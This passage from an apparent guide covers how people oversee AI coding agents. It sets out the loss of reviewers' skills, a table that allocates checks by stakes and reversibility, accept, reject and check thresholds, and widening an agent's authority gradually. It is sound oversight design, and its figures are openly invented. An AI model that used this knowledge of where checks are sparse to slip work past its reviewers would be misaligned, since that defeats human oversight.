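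Checking also keeps people in practice. Bainbridge's warning that plant operators lose skills they don't use applies to programmers too. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." If a programmer accepts every change for a year because each check is worth only $7.20, her detection rate may have fallen well below 30% by the time the agent starts making more mistakes. The rule for a single check doesn't account for this loss, because it builds up over many skipped checks. A team can set aside some work for people to do themselves or check in full, and treat the cost as training.

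### Spending checks by stakes and reversibility

Most supervisors can't check everything, so they have to choose the checks that are most useful. The table applies the same invented figures to four kinds of change at the billing firm, each with a 1.2% chance of a fault and a $10 check that catches half of the faults.

| Change | Loss if a fault gets through | Value of the check | Sensible policy |
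|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on a help page | $50 | $0.30 | Accept, and check a sample |
| Tax rule that the firm first tries on last month's invoices | $480 | $2.88 | Accept, and check a sample |
| Tax rule that goes live immediately | $2,000 | $12 | Check every one |
| Script that deletes old payment records | $50,000 | None, because a clean result would not justify accepting it | Have a person do it, or make it reversible |

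The second and third rows describe the same change. The trial run catches 80% of the faults, and fixing one at that stage costs $100, so the average loss falls to 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $480.

Making an action reversible can be more useful than checking it. If the firm copies the payment records before running the deletion script, and restoring them costs $500, the most dangerous change in the table needs only a sampled check. This works only if someone notices the mistake before the copy is gone. When an action can't be made reversible, the best time to check is just before it happens. The firm can undo a merged change in minutes, but not a bill that a customer has already paid, so checking the first batch of invoices before they go out may be more useful than checking the code again.

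The chance of a fault also differs between kinds of work. In the pull requests that Gong and colleagues studied, descriptions of routine maintenance were four times as likely to badly mismatch the code as descriptions of documentation changes. A team should use its own rates if it has them.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that if a quick check gives a reliable probability that the work is right, the best policy is to accept the work when that probability is above one threshold, reject it below a lower one, and check it closely in between. Suppose a close check costs a firm $100 and always gives the right verdict, accepting a faulty change costs $2,000, and rejecting a sound one costs $300. The firm should then accept changes that are at least 95% likely to be right, reject those that are less than a third likely to be right, and closely check the rest. Google's fact-checkers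 used a simpler version, sending people only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence. The policy fails if the probabilities are wrong, so a team should also check a random sample of the accepted changes.

Good results on one kind of work are a reason to check that kind less, but not other kinds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, using only evidence from that class, and always requiring a minimum of human approval. By that standard, if 600 tax fixes passed their checks, reviewers could check only a sample of future tax fixes, but a script that deletes payment records would still need a person's approval.
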